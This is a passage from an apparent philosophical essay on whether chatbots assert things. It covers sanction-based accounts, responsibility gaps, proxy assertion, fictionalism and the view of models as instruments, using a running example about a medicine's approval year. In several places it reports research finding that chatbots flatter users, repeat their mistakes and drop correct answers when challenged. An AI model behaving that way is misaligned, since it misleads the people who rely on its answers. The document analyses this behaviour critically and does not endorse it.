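Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people about the mental capacities of ChatGPT and other beings. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots, though not above that of adults, and its capacity for experience below that of everything except robots. It made no difference whether they had read a news story that described language models in human terms or one that used computational metaphors. By contrast, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that presentation can matter. The results are compatible, since a metaphor in a news story is a weaker prompt than presenting a program as a companion. But if a product's label can change which mental capacities people attribute to it, people are not simply detecting the capacities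 it has.

It is also unclear what people mean by their answers. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, points out that of two people who use the same words to say a chatbot is conscious, one may be pretending while the other believes it or is even deluded. People who say "ChatGPT told me" may differ in the same way. Cappelen and Dever argue in a chapter that such remarks are neither loose talk nor pretence, but a rating scale cannot distinguish either of those from a literal claim. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) adds that people may describe the same robot very differently depending on how a researcher elicits the description, and criticises studies that infer people's views directly from questionnaire answers. Researchers in HERA's *NIHAI* project are running experiments on whether people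 apply the same norms of assertion to chatbots as to human partners, which is closer to the present question.

How much such survey findings could settle depends on what assertion is. If asserting requires beliefs and intentions, surveys show only what users think about chatbots, which does not determine whether chatbots assert anything. Surveys are more relevant if asserting is a status that a community confers by holding speakers to certain norms, much as people make a banknote money by treating it as money. They then help to show whether the community has conferred that status. Even so, it would not be enough for people to say in a survey that a chatbot lied. They would have to treat chatbots as speakers in practice, and chatbots would have to be the kind of thing that such treatment can affect.

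### Outputs with a descriptive function

One way to count chatbots as making assertions is to revise the theory of assertion. In an earlier book, Cappelen and Dever suggested that current theories were probably "parochial" and "too anthropocentric", and predicted that a more abstract notion of assertion would fit machines. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that anyone who proposes this must produce the new theory and show that it is better than the old ones, which Cappelen and Dever did not attempt. But some existing theories, such as the functional account defended by Graham and others, already refer little to the speaker's mind.

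Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, build on this idea by arguing that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have descriptive functions and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. An output has a descriptive function if, roughly, its purpose is to be true or informative. A base model, which has only been pretrained, fails the first requirement. Its function is to produce likely text, and it does this equally well when it continues a medical leaflet with the correct approval year and when it continues a novel with an invented one. Models fine-tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness" (agreement with a source), may meet the requirement.

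Williams and Bayne give a similar reason for taking chatbot assertion seriously. Many of the ways people use chatbots depend on the outputs being informative often enough, and this helps explain why chatbots continue to exist. Williams and Bayne also note that the same false sentence counts as a fault in an answer about medicine but not in a short story the user requested. This difference makes sense only if some outputs present things as facts and others do not.

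On the functional account, the chatbot that guessed the approval year meets the first requirement as fully as the one that found the regulator's page, provided that developers tuned both for correctness. An answer can have the function of being true even when the model has no evidence for it, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails. This fits human speech, in which a guess stated without hedging is still an assertion.

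Training may not give a model this function. If raters reward answers they like, the model's function may be to please raters. Stone and Stojnić cite 2024 work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that many chatbots gave warmer feedback on things the user was invested in and often repeated the user's mistakes. Automatic checks on calculations and code are better evidence of a descriptive function, because their results don't depend on whether an answer pleases anyone. A chatbot might then have the function of being correct in arithmetic, while its function in literary criticism would be less clear.

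A descriptive function is not enough for assertion. A thermometer and a recorded station announcement both have one, but neither makes assertions. Butlin and Viebahn therefore add their second requirement.

### Whether anyone can sanction a chatbot

The second requirement rests on the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. Williams and Bayne quote Peter Pagin's comparison with chess, which nobody can play unless the rules are in force. A dog that nudges a pawn two squares forward conforms to the rules without playing. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) makes the same distinction for language. If an English speaker pronounces "tiger" as Germans do, someone can correct them, and they can ask on whose authority. A system that merely reproduces the regular pronunciation takes no part in that exchange.

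One also can't tell from the sentence alone which norm applies. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) explains that someone reading aloud has to say what is printed, whatever she believes, while a belief norm on assertion forbids her to assert even a truth she does not believe. The chatbot that copied the year from the regulator's page might be doing something more like reading aloud than asserting. One could require that the chatbot understand the norm of assertion or commit itself to it before the norm applies, but that again raises the question of whether it has a mind. Butlin and Viebahn instead require that others be able to sanction it when it breaks the norm.

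Butlin and Viebahn break this second requirement into three elements. Hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots clearly meet the first, because people can and do notice which ones are reliable. Butlin and Viebahn allow that some may also meet the second, since human assessments shape a model's dispositions during fine-tuning. But they write, in a passage that Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, that when people mark a system down "there is no sense in which this is bad for the systems". Even fine-tuned models therefore fail the requirement and make no assertions. Butlin and Viebahn do accept that people can use a model to make assertions of their own, called proxy assertions.

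They support this verdict with the example of an improved thermometer. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. Although people track its accuracy and their complaints lead to corrections, it seems implausible that the thermometer asserts anything or that anyone has sanctioned it.

Penalties in training look much like the button. A low score from a rater changes what the model will produce, but it does not follow that the model has lost anything. The rater who gives the low score is also usually not the reader whom the model later misinforms, whereas a person who gives a friend the wrong date loses standing with that friend. When the penalty comes from an automatic check, no agent imposes it.

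In conversation, at least, correction comes from the hearer. Williams and Bayne say people expect someone who asserts something to defend it, give reasons for it, avoid immediately contradicting it and retract it if it proves unsupported. They think advanced chatbots meet these expectations impressively well, though far from perfectly. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, would call this responsiveness to norms. Leighton thinks language models have this responsiveness, and so take part in linguistic practice, but lack ownership of the norms, which means treating one's claims as commitments for which others can hold one to account.

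Sharma and colleagues give a reason to doubt even the responsiveness of the chatbots they tested, which often switched to inaccurate information when users challenged correct answers. Suppose a user objects to the correct year and the chatbot replies, "You're right, it was 1997." This has the form of a retraction, but commitment to a claim includes being entitled to stand by it when the objection is bad. A system that gives way to good and bad objections alike is responding to displeasure. Better training could correct this, and a chatbot that reopened the regulator's page and stood firm would behave much more like someone committed to a claim. Being corrected would still usually have no consequences for it, since the same model may start a new conversation with its credibility intact unless the company has saved the exchange or retrained the model on it.

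The most drastic penalty for an unreliable model is withdrawal from service, which seems to remove every opportunity to speak. Withdrawal is bad for the company, which loses revenue and reputation, but it is bad for the model only if the model has some interest in staying in use. Without such an interest, withdrawing a model punishes it no more than withdrawing a car with faulty brakes punishes the car. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests would probably require a system to be conscious, or to care about some properties of itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think that current systems meet either condition.

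Cappelen and Dever would dispute the claim that models cannot suffer sanctions. They say it would be natural to extend their thesis to include the claim that things can be better or worse for language models. If they are right, models can suffer sanctions. But then the account that was supposed to avoid starting from a mind depends on the Hog Argument to show this, so it does not independently support that argument.

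The demand for interests may be a mistake. A dying man who tells a nurse where to find his will has little to lose by being wrong, but he surely asserts something. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that their demand concerns the kind of being he is, not what he stands to lose on this occasion. The thermometer example supports the demand less than it seems to, because a thermometer lacks far more than interests. It cannot explain a reading, answer a question about it or defend it when challenged. To show that interests make the difference, one would need a system that could do all those things, had no interests and still seemed not to assert. A chatbot may be such a system, but whether it asserts is the point in dispute.

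### The responsibility gap

Löhr starts from the same link between speech and accountability but draws a different lesson. In one example, someone who says that a bank opens on Sundays owes the hearer a true statement and a good reason for making it. This obligation is directed to the hearer, who can demand an apology or an excuse, while a stranger normally cannot. Löhr then imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that continues to learn from its owner after she buys it. It states that a film starts at eight, which is correct in Hong Kong, but its owner is back in Amsterdam. The example raises the question of who owes her an apology.

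In Löhr's view, Amazon is not responsible for each wrong answer that Alexa 2.0 gives. The company sold a product that has to make mistakes in order to learn, and its engineers can neither predict nor control the individual sentences it produces. Löhr borrows a comparison from Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 described a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own program since installation. Amazon would still have to answer for racist remarks, for orders that the device handles, and for a device that never improves. But if a technician finds the device in working order, nobody at Amazon can do much about one wrong film time. Alexa 2.0 itself does not seem able to have obligations to anyone, so Löhr says there is a speech act responsibility gap. Sparrow et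 al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, report that most critics who have considered the matter think a human being must always be responsible for what machines do.

This leaves a choice between widening the notion of responsibility, so that a chatbot can be responsible for its own statements, and denying that its outputs are speech. Löhr prefers the first, because the second would leave people with no way to describe what chatbots do. The only words they have for these exchanges, such as "state", "promise" and "apologise", all imply that someone has taken on a commitment.

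The second option seems less problematic. As Stone and Stojnić observe, people say that a test or a search "found" something without crediting it with a mind. They can also say that a chatbot produced a sentence, that the sentence means the film starts at eight and that it is false, without implying that the chatbot should apologize for it. Leighton's distinction offers a middle way of describing the chatbot, as taking part in the conversation without being accountable for it. People could keep saying "it told me", which would be odd to give up, but mean less by it, as they do when they say that a clock tells the time.

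Widening responsibility is harder to assess, because the answer depends on what the wider notion would include. Suppose it means that the owner may complain, and that Alexa 2.0 will then produce an apology and check the time zone in future. That would be useful, but the thermometer with the button already does as much, apart from the apology. If it means that Alexa 2.0 must bear some loss for the error, then Alexa 2.0 must have interests, and changing the meaning of "responsible" cannot settle whether it does.

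Löhr's example also makes the gap look wider than it is for many chatbots. Amazon has an excuse because Alexa 2.0 is still adapting to one household. A company does not have that excuse if its chatbot runs on weights fixed before release and gives every user the same wrong approval year. The company could have tested the answer or connected the chatbot to the regulator's records. A user who relied on the wrong year could reasonably expect the company to take responsibility for it, and some philosophers hold that the company, not the chatbot, made the assertion.

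## The view that the words belong to someone else, or to a fiction

When a spokesperson announces that the city council approves the money for a new bus station, the council speaks through her, even if she voted against it herself. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, and they call the party that speaks through someone else the principal. If a company can speak through a chatbot in the same way, then the company told the reader that the medicine was approved in 1998, even if the chatbot has no interests or commitments of its own. Other philosophers think the speaker is an earlier writer whose words the chatbot reports, or a character in a game of make-believe.

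### Speaking through a machine

Nickel (2013) developed the idea in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* for programs much simpler than language models, such as those that give driving directions. Nickel separates the content of an utterance from its force, which is what someone does by uttering it, such as asserting, asking or threatening. Perhaps no person had ever thought of the route from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that Google Maps produces, so Nickel credits the system with the content. But the system cannot take responsibility for what it says. The force therefore belongs to whoever is responsible, which may be the person or company that deploys the system, or nobody. Nickel compares the system to eight-year-old Lisa, whose father, Bart, sends her out for whole wheat flour. Lisa settles the details and does the talking, but Bart is the person to ask about why they bought that flour.

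Law and custom partly settle who is responsible. Nickel imagines an airline whose program keeps selling tickets at the old price after a price rise. The airline says the sales don't bind it because the program did not express the airline's intentions. In effect, it claims that nobody made the offer.

However, responsibility does not reliably show who said something. A person may be responsible for a bite that their dog inflicted. *When AI chatbots lie, companies are liable* (Eckert 2026) describes a case in which a German court held a clinic liable for its chatbot's false claims about its doctors' titles. Even if the clinic is liable for those claims, it may not have made them.

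Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, look instead at what the principal has already committed itself to. A state that taxes everyone at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from a woman who earned $50,000, even if nobody in the government has ever thought about her. An official who writes to her for the money speaks for the state, as long as the official stays within the state's commitments. Green and Michel argue that a machine could do the same. They imagine police robots, RobotCops, that patrol a German motorway, question speeding drivers and choose between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. When a RobotCop speaks within the police department's commitments, the department speaks through it. The robot needs something like beliefs and objectives, but it does not have to intend that drivers recognise its intentions, which Grice's followers require of a speaker. Green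 and Michel doubt that a simpler system, which only photographs cars and sends letters, asserts anything. They claim only that machines like the RobotCops are possible.

On this account, it doesn't matter that nobody foresaw a particular output. Suppose the medicine's manufacturer puts a chatbot on its website and connects it to the company's records, which give the year as 1998. If the chatbot answers "1998", the company has said so, whether or not anyone there expected the question.

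The case is harder if the chatbot answers "1997", which the company would deny. If a machine speaks for its principal only when its words follow from the principal's commitments, the company has not asserted this, and it could never assert anything false through its chatbot unless its own records were wrong. Green and Michel cannot want this result, because they hold that an official who falsifies the figures in a tax letter has lied on the state's behalf. They would do better to say that a principal authorises a kind of statement, such as answers about its products, and is committed to whatever its proxy says of that kind. The company has then asserted that approval came in 1997, much as a shop tells a caller something false when its receptionist gives the wrong opening hours. If the chatbot recommends a presidential candidate, the company has asserted nothing, because it did not authorise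 statements of that kind.

This version of the account seems right for the manufacturer's chatbot, but it requires someone to have authorised the chatbot to speak for them. Williams and Bayne object that in most conversations with chatbots no one has clearly done so. A person is speaking through the recorded announcement "Please mind the gap", and through a text message that Siri reads aloud, but no one is speaking in the same way through an answer that an algorithm has just composed. Williams and Bayne think that Green and Michel's account works only where an organisation has deployed a chatbot to speak for it and has endorsed its outputs in advance. A developer that offers a chatbot for every topic, and warns users to check the answers, has hardly endorsed them in advance. If the developer were still the principal, it would be asserting 1998 to one user and 1997 to another in the same minute.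 Sparrow et al. warn more generally against holding people responsible for machine outputs over which they had no control.

Even if a chatbot has a principal to speak for, Williams and Bayne, following Butlin and Viebahn, see a dilemma for the proxy account. Some proxies only read out a script. Others are free to interpret what the principal thinks, so they make their own assertions about the principal's views and can be sanctioned for them. If chatbots are like the script-readers, so are talking clocks, and the account leaves out everything that makes chatbots seem more like speakers than talking clocks. If chatbots are like the interpreters, a defender has to show that they understand what they say and have the attitudes that assertion requires, which the proxy account was supposed to make unnecessary.

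The comparison with clocks is a weaker objection to the proxy account than it seems. If a station's talking clock is wrong, the station has arguably told its passengers the wrong time, however simple the clock is. That account is about who made the claim, and it can leave open what else the machine can do. But it leaves a general-purpose chatbot's answer about the medicine without a speaker, unless someone further back in the process counts as the speaker.

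### Reporting what someone would say

Nickel did not count translation and summarising programs as authors of what they produce, because they only convey what a text already says. The chatbot that copied the year from the regulator's page did much the same. Perhaps, then, it was reporting the regulator's word. At the UC Irvine conference in February 2026, the philosopher Ted Mark proposed a similar account of language models in general. The talk's title, "Oratio Obliqua and the Grammar of Large Language Models", uses the Latin term for indirect speech, as in "The regulator says that the medicine won approval in 1998". Mark argues that models can, at least in theory, reliably report what some speaker E would say in reply to a prompt. A person S is then justified in believing a claim p because of a model's output if four conditions hold:

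1. E is an authority on a subject to which p is relevant.
2. There is an utterance in which E asserts that p.
3. The model reliably reports the content of that assertion.
4. S justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter of it.

Mark's conditions separate the copied year from the guessed one, even though the two outputs look exactly the same. With the regulator as E, the chatbot that copied the year meets the first three conditions, and a reader who sees the link can easily meet the fourth. The guess fails only the third condition. The regulator is an authority and did announce the approval in 1998, but the model never saw the announcement. The model would have produced a typical year whatever the regulator had said, so it was not a reliable reporter.

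For the recalled year, E could still be the regulator if the training documents that gave 1998 all took it from the regulator. But the reader cannot tell, because the output names no one. To meet the fourth condition, she would need some reason to think that the model was reporting what an authority said, even if she did not know which authority.

The chatbot that subtracted ten from 2008 does not seem to be reporting what anyone said, because none of the documents it found mentioned 1998. Even if the regulator would give 1998 when asked, the second condition would not be met, because it requires an actual utterance. The reader may still be justified in some other way, since Mark presents the conditions as sufficient for justification, not necessary.

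Suppose sixty training documents give the regulator's year, which is correct, and forty repeat a newspaper's mistake and give 1997. A model may then assign a substantial probability to each year, and since the surrounding software usually picks tokens partly at random, one user may get the regulator's year and another the newspaper's. E cannot be whoever wrote what the model outputs, because then the newspaper's mistake would count as a faithful report too. E also cannot be a blend of all hundred authors, since a blend has never asserted anything. If E is the regulator, the model is a reliable reporter only if something makes it follow the regulator even when most documents give another year. A search of the regulator's website can do this, and perhaps so can a question that asks for the official date. Otherwise, Mark's account does not settle whose word the user has received.

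Some outputs have no earlier speaker. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) examines the idea that models, like libraries, are cultural technologies, and finds a difficulty in cases where a model uses a new name for a new thing. A chatbot might compile a list of medicines approved in 1998, call it the Heron list and correctly state that the Heron list has 31 entries, which nobody has said before. The paper suggests that one could explain such cases if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has these attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. This solution is simple, but it treats the model, rather than an earlier speaker, as the source of the words.

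### A game of make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats the speaker as fictional. Like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Mallory holds that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless. To explain how people still learn from them, Mallory uses Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, on which something is fictional if the players of a game of make-believe are supposed to imagine it. Props help determine what the players are supposed to imagine. A banana can serve as the dagger that stabs Caesar in a play, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. In the same way, the string of characters on the screen is a prop in a game in which an assistant tells the user that the medicine won approval in 1998. The assistant is a character, not the program, so Siri can remain the same character when its software changes.

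Mallory's main example is ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He concluded that even a brief exchange with a simple program could produce delusions in normal people. But if she had believed the program was a person, she might have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory finds it more plausible that she was like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and that she wanted privacy while she wrote about personal matters.

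People can learn facts from make-believe when they use it to find out about the prop or the world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, her listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is, without believing anything false about Italy. "Siri says the film is on at eight" works similarly. On Mallory's view, the sentence is literally false, because Siri says things only within the game of make-believe. But the listener can still learn when the film starts, without believing that anybody spoke.

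This does not yet explain why he should trust the time, since people can also play a game in which spirits answer questions through a Ouija board. Mallory answers that a useful prop corresponds to the facts reliably and systematically. A pocket calculator doesn't know any arithmetic, but it displays the numeral that a person would write after working out the sum correctly. The recalled approval year corresponds to the facts in this way and the guess does not, although in both games an assistant says exactly the same thing. A reader therefore cannot tell from the make-believe which answer to trust. Mallory accepts this, and treats what outputs mean and what people can learn from them as separate questions.

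Williams and Bayne find the comparison with calculators unsatisfactory. For Mallory, a chatbot is only a more convincing prop than a calculator, just as the characters in recent video games are more convincing than Pac-Man but no more real. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are closer to human speakers in substance as well as appearance, partly because models may have belief-like states, and they prefer to class the outputs as proto-assertion, a partial form of assertion. Mallory's reply is that a parrot's brain may represent many things without its speech meaning anything, so evidence of belief-like states would not by itself show that a chatbot's words express them. Mallory also compares talking to a chatbot with using a scientific model, which some philosophers regard as make-believe too. Williams and Bayne object that if all scientific theories are fictions in this sense, it becomes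 hard to distinguish a fictional speaker from a literal one.

There is also reason to doubt that users are pretending. Mallory argues that they must either believe they are dealing with an agent, which would be mass delusion, or make-believe that they are. But a traveller who reads a departures board does neither, because she is just reading the words as English. Mallory holds that even using a calculator involves make-believe, which suggests that the term covers nearly any use of symbols that nobody intended. Mallory also admits that some people are not pretending, such as those who argue with a Twitter bot they believe is human. If the fiction depends on the user's imagination, the same output can be fiction for one reader and not for another.

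*Fictionalism about Personas* argues instead that a chatbot's persona is a fictional character the model generates. People can predict a chatbot's behaviour quite well by treating it as a persona with beliefs and desires. Realists say the model has the persona's mental states, and simulationists say it simulates the persona. The paper argues that realism cannot explain how training would produce the mental states. Fictionalism helps account for the people on Twitter, since a character in a novel is still fictional even if a reader mistakes the novel for a memoir. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a novelist invites readers to imagine things, and it is not clear who invites the user to imagine anything when a chatbot answers a question about a medicine.

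### Fiction with search, tools and images

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches fictionalism by asking what language models are models of. In Ruyant's view, what a model represents depends on norms of appropriate use, which its makers, institutions or established practice can set. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing the map, even though it may be accurate. Developers select high-quality texts, filter out insults and then train the language model to respond as a helpful assistant. Ruyant concludes that the model represents a class of texts that its makers regard as appropriate, and does not represent the world directly. A chatbot's answer is an imagined text of this class. It can become a real one if a person adopts it, as an imagined bridge becomes real when engineers build it. A doctor who pastes a chatbot's sentence "The medicine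 won approval in 1998" into a letter therefore asserts it herself.

If Ruyant is right, a reader who takes the chatbot's answer as a direct statement about the medicine is mistaking a model of language for a model of the world. Ruyant argues partly that many tokens are fragments of words, which don't stand for anything in the world. But letters don't either, and people write true sentences with them. Ruyant's better argument is that developers train language models on texts, whereas they train a model of molecules on data about molecules. Still, Ruyant allows that facts about the world leave traces in language and that people can draw conclusions about the world from those traces. Drawing such a conclusion may be all that a reader of the recalled year needs to do.

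Ruyant considers only text, and extends the conclusion to image generators and Go-playing programs only insofar as they are not trained on direct "worldly" inputs. Many chatbots now accept photographs, and their developers train them on images as well as words. When a user gives such a chatbot a photograph of a medicine box and asks how many tablets are left, the answer depends on the box, even if no text has ever described it. Photographs may be representations too, but so are the measurements in a set of molecular data.

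Adding search and tools to a language model changes how people use it, even if its training stays the same. A company that connects its chatbot to the regulator's website and gives it a program for checking calculations has built it to answer questions about the world, and its customers use it for that. If makers and established practice set the norms, this should change what the outputs represent. Ruyant would say that vendors are encouraging misuse, but that position was easier to defend when the product only continued text.

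Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, does not dispute Ruyant's view of what models represent, but treats whether the facts can still correct an output as a separate question. A model with only its training text can at best inherit corrections people made before training, while search, code execution and images can let new facts affect the answer. A text could then be a fiction in Ruyant's sense and still change when the facts do. For example, if the medicine's market protection had ended in 2009, the chatbot that did the subtraction would have answered "1999".

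Mallory's version applies to these systems more easily, because it covered chatbots that search databases or the internet from the start. Better access to the facts makes a chatbot a better prop, but it also leaves less for the pretence to explain. Someone who checks the subtraction learns the approval year from two documented facts and some arithmetic, and she would learn it just as well without imagining that an assistant told her.

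## The view that the model is an instrument

A person who reads 38.4°C on a clinical thermometer believes that she has a fever. She relies on the thermometer because its readings rise and fall with body temperature, and she does not suppose or pretend that it told her anything. On the instrument view, people can learn from a chatbot in the same way. At the UC Irvine conference, Greco presented this "External Instrument Model" as one of four accounts of how people come to know things from generative AI. The account does not require a speaker, and it can leave open whether a language model believes anything. But a reading supports a belief only under certain conditions, and language models meet some of these conditions much better than others.

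### When a reading supports a belief

In the chapter *Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial* (2006), Ernest Sosa argues that what an instrument presents as true is reliable only if it belongs to some field, and the instrument is built and placed so that it would not easily present any falsehood in that field. A clinical thermometer's field is human body temperature, and it has to be placed where it can measure this, such as under a tongue. A thermometer stuck at 38.4°C fails the condition even when the patient's temperature is 38.4°C, because it would easily give a false reading at other temperatures. Grindrod (2019), in *Computational beliefs*, applies Sosa's conditions to programs that learn from data, such as Google Maps when it reports a traffic jam.

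Sosa thinks that the user also needs "a rational basis" for trusting an instrument, whereas people may trust their senses by default. Grindrod illustrates this with an app that appears on Bertrand's phone and reports that someone in California has read his paper. Bertrand has no idea who made the app or how it works. Even if it is accurate, he seems to have no reason yet to believe it. He could get one by checking its reports for a while, hearing about its accuracy from someone he trusts, or learning that its maker would not have released it unless it worked.

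Few people test their own thermometers, so in practice they rely on the maker. Goldberg (2017), in *Epistemically engineered environments*, argues that shared practices entitle people to expect designers and manufacturers to make instruments that are reliable and that users can interpret. People may also be entitled to expect maintenance. Suppose a station clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago and a passenger reads the correct time from it. Philosophers usually treat this as a Gettier case. Goldberg suggests that if passengers are entitled to expect the staff to check the clock, and the staff have not done so, the passenger's belief may not even be justified. Users are also entitled to expect that someone will tell them about changes that affect how they should use an instrument. A company that replaces the model behind a chatbot and keeps the old name may fail to meet that expectation.

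### Readings that follow the facts

Three of the four chatbots that gave the medicine's approval year would have given a different year if regulators had approved it in 1999. They recalled the year, copied it or calculated it by subtraction. The fourth guessed, and would still have said 1998. Its answer is like the reading on a thermometer with 37°C painted on the glass, which is correct for most people but doesn't depend on their temperature.

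The chatbot that copied the year from the regulator's page is a mixed case. Grindrod does not count beliefs formed through a search engine as instrument-based in the relevant sense, because people write most web pages and the search engine only leads to what they wrote. A reader of the copied year therefore relies on the chatbot much as she would rely on a telescope to read a distant notice. She needs the telescope to show the letters correctly and the notice to give the right year.

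An instrument's readings should also stay the same when only irrelevant things change. A thermometer does not read higher because the patient says he feels hot. A language model's output depends on its whole input, including how the user phrased the question and any hint of the answer she expects. The models that Sharma and colleagues tested often changed correct answers when users objected to them. If someone who suspects that approval came in 1997 asks the chatbot to confirm it, and it does, the answer may only reflect her own opinion. This is worse than a random error of the same size, because the people who most need correcting are the least likely to be corrected.

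She can partly protect herself by asking again in a new conversation, using different words and leaving out her own view. If the year changes with the wording, she has found a fault. Consistent answers rule out only some faults, just as five identical readings from the same bathroom scales don't show that the scales are accurate. A mistake repeated throughout the training documents will come back however she asks.

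### An instrument with no stated range

Makers print a thermometer's measuring range on the device or in its leaflet, and many digital thermometers show an error message when the temperature is outside that range. A general-purpose chatbot will answer questions about famous and obscure medicines in the same fluent style. Its maker may warn that it can make mistakes, but a warning that applies equally to every answer does not help anyone decide which answers to check.

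This makes Sosa's condition hard to apply. If the chatbot's field is everything people ask about, the chatbot fails the condition, because it could easily present a falsehood. If the field is the approval dates of widely documented medicines, it may pass, but the reader then needs a way to know that her question belongs to that field. The same difficulty seems to be why a draft American evidence rule would exempt only basic scientific instruments from its tests for machine output.

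An invented example shows what the reader loses. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time about well-documented medicines and 60% of the time about obscure ones, and that 70% of the questions people ask it are about the well-documented kind. Its overall accuracy is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.665 + 0.180 = 0.845, or 84.5%.

Ben, a pharmacist, can tell which medicines are well documented, but Ann cannot. He can put 95% confidence in the chatbot's answers about well-documented medicines and only 60% in its answers about obscure ones. Ann has no grounds for treating any answer differently from the rest, so for her every answer comes from a source that is right 84.5% of the time. Over 1,000 questions, the chatbot makes 155 mistakes, 120 of them about obscure medicines. If Ben believes the 700 answers about well-documented medicines and looks up the others, he will form 35 false beliefs.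 Ann can believe every answer and form 155 false beliefs, believe none and miss 845 true answers, or look up all 1,000 medicines herself, which would leave her little need for the chatbot.

When Ann and Ben read the same correct answer about a well-documented medicine, Ben has better support for believing it, although the chatbot has done the same for both. A principle in Sosa's *Dreams and Skeptics* (2005) explains this. If a source can be trusted only under some condition, the condition must hold and the believer must be guided by it. Ben accepts the answer because the medicine is well documented, whereas Ann would have accepted it anyway.

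The 84.5% figure may also be wrong for Ann, because it depends on what other people ask. If she works in a clinic for rare diseases and 70% of her questions are about obscure medicines, the same chatbot will be right for her only 70.5% of the time. A published accuracy score has this weakness whenever the test questions differ from the user's own.

### Confidence and calibration

The chatbot could do Ben's sorting for Ann if it attached a suitable confidence to each answer. Calibrating an instrument usually means comparing its readings with a known standard and correcting them. A language model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

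Calibration alone would not be enough. If the invented chatbot attached "84.5% confident" to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but Ann couldn't use the number to tell the two kinds of medicine apart. She needs the number to be higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

Poor calibration, on the other hand, can be harmless if it is consistent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that a clock that always runs eight minutes fast is in a good sense reliable, since one only has to know how to read it. Similarly, if a model's "90%" always meant 70%, users could learn to correct for it. But if "90%" means 85% for history and 40% for rare medicines, a user needs a separate correction for each subject, so she again needs to know the range.

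In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Long Phan and colleagues tested models on expert-level questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. The models in the original tests answered fewer than 15% of the questions correctly, and their calibration errors exceeded 70%. Calibration error is roughly the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. The researchers had selected questions that leading models got wrong, so these models were bound to do poorly, and later models score much higher. The results don't show how large the gap is on everyday questions, but they do show that at the limit of those models' abilities, stated confidence gave almost no warning of errors.

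Developers can also choose how readily a model declines to answer. Grindrod describes a similar choice in a program that looks for cancer cells. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini got slightly more questions right, but a reader deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know how often the model is right when it does answer. That figure is about 24% for o4-mini and 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Neither is high enough to justify believing an answer to a question of this difficulty, though a refusal at least resembles a thermometer's error message.

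A malfunction can be hard to notice when the model does not refuse to answer. A broken thermometer often shows nothing, or shows 60°C, which no patient could have, but a faulty language model typically produces another plausible sentence. Mostly, only users who look for signs of error will find them, such as a dead link or a different year on the next attempt. Engineers cannot simply find the fault by inspecting the weights either. Grindrod notes that the best way to learn how a neural network handles data is often to try it on many inputs and study the outputs.

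### Proofs that a machine has checked

In mathematics, a second machine can sometimes check a model's output. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers computed from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that some terms in the determinant have minus signs. There is a fast way to compute the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a table with n rows grows faster than any fixed power of n. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) steps are necessary, and OpenAI's gives the same expression with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power of n equals exp(c log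 n) for some constant c, so both bounds grow faster because they raise log n to a power greater than 1.

Before that day, a chatbot might well have answered "VP ≠ VNP" to anyone who asked, because most experts believed it and the training text would have reflected their opinion. The answer would have been true, but the person asking would have had only an unchecked instrument reading, which would have followed expert opinion even if the experts were wrong.

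The released proofs came with versions in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from definitions, axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean version, which has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. Claude's reliability hardly matters here, because even if it had failed at a thousand earlier attempts, Lean would still have accepted only an argument that works. The instrument reading to rely on is Lean's acceptance, which depends on whether the steps are valid and not on how plausible they sound.

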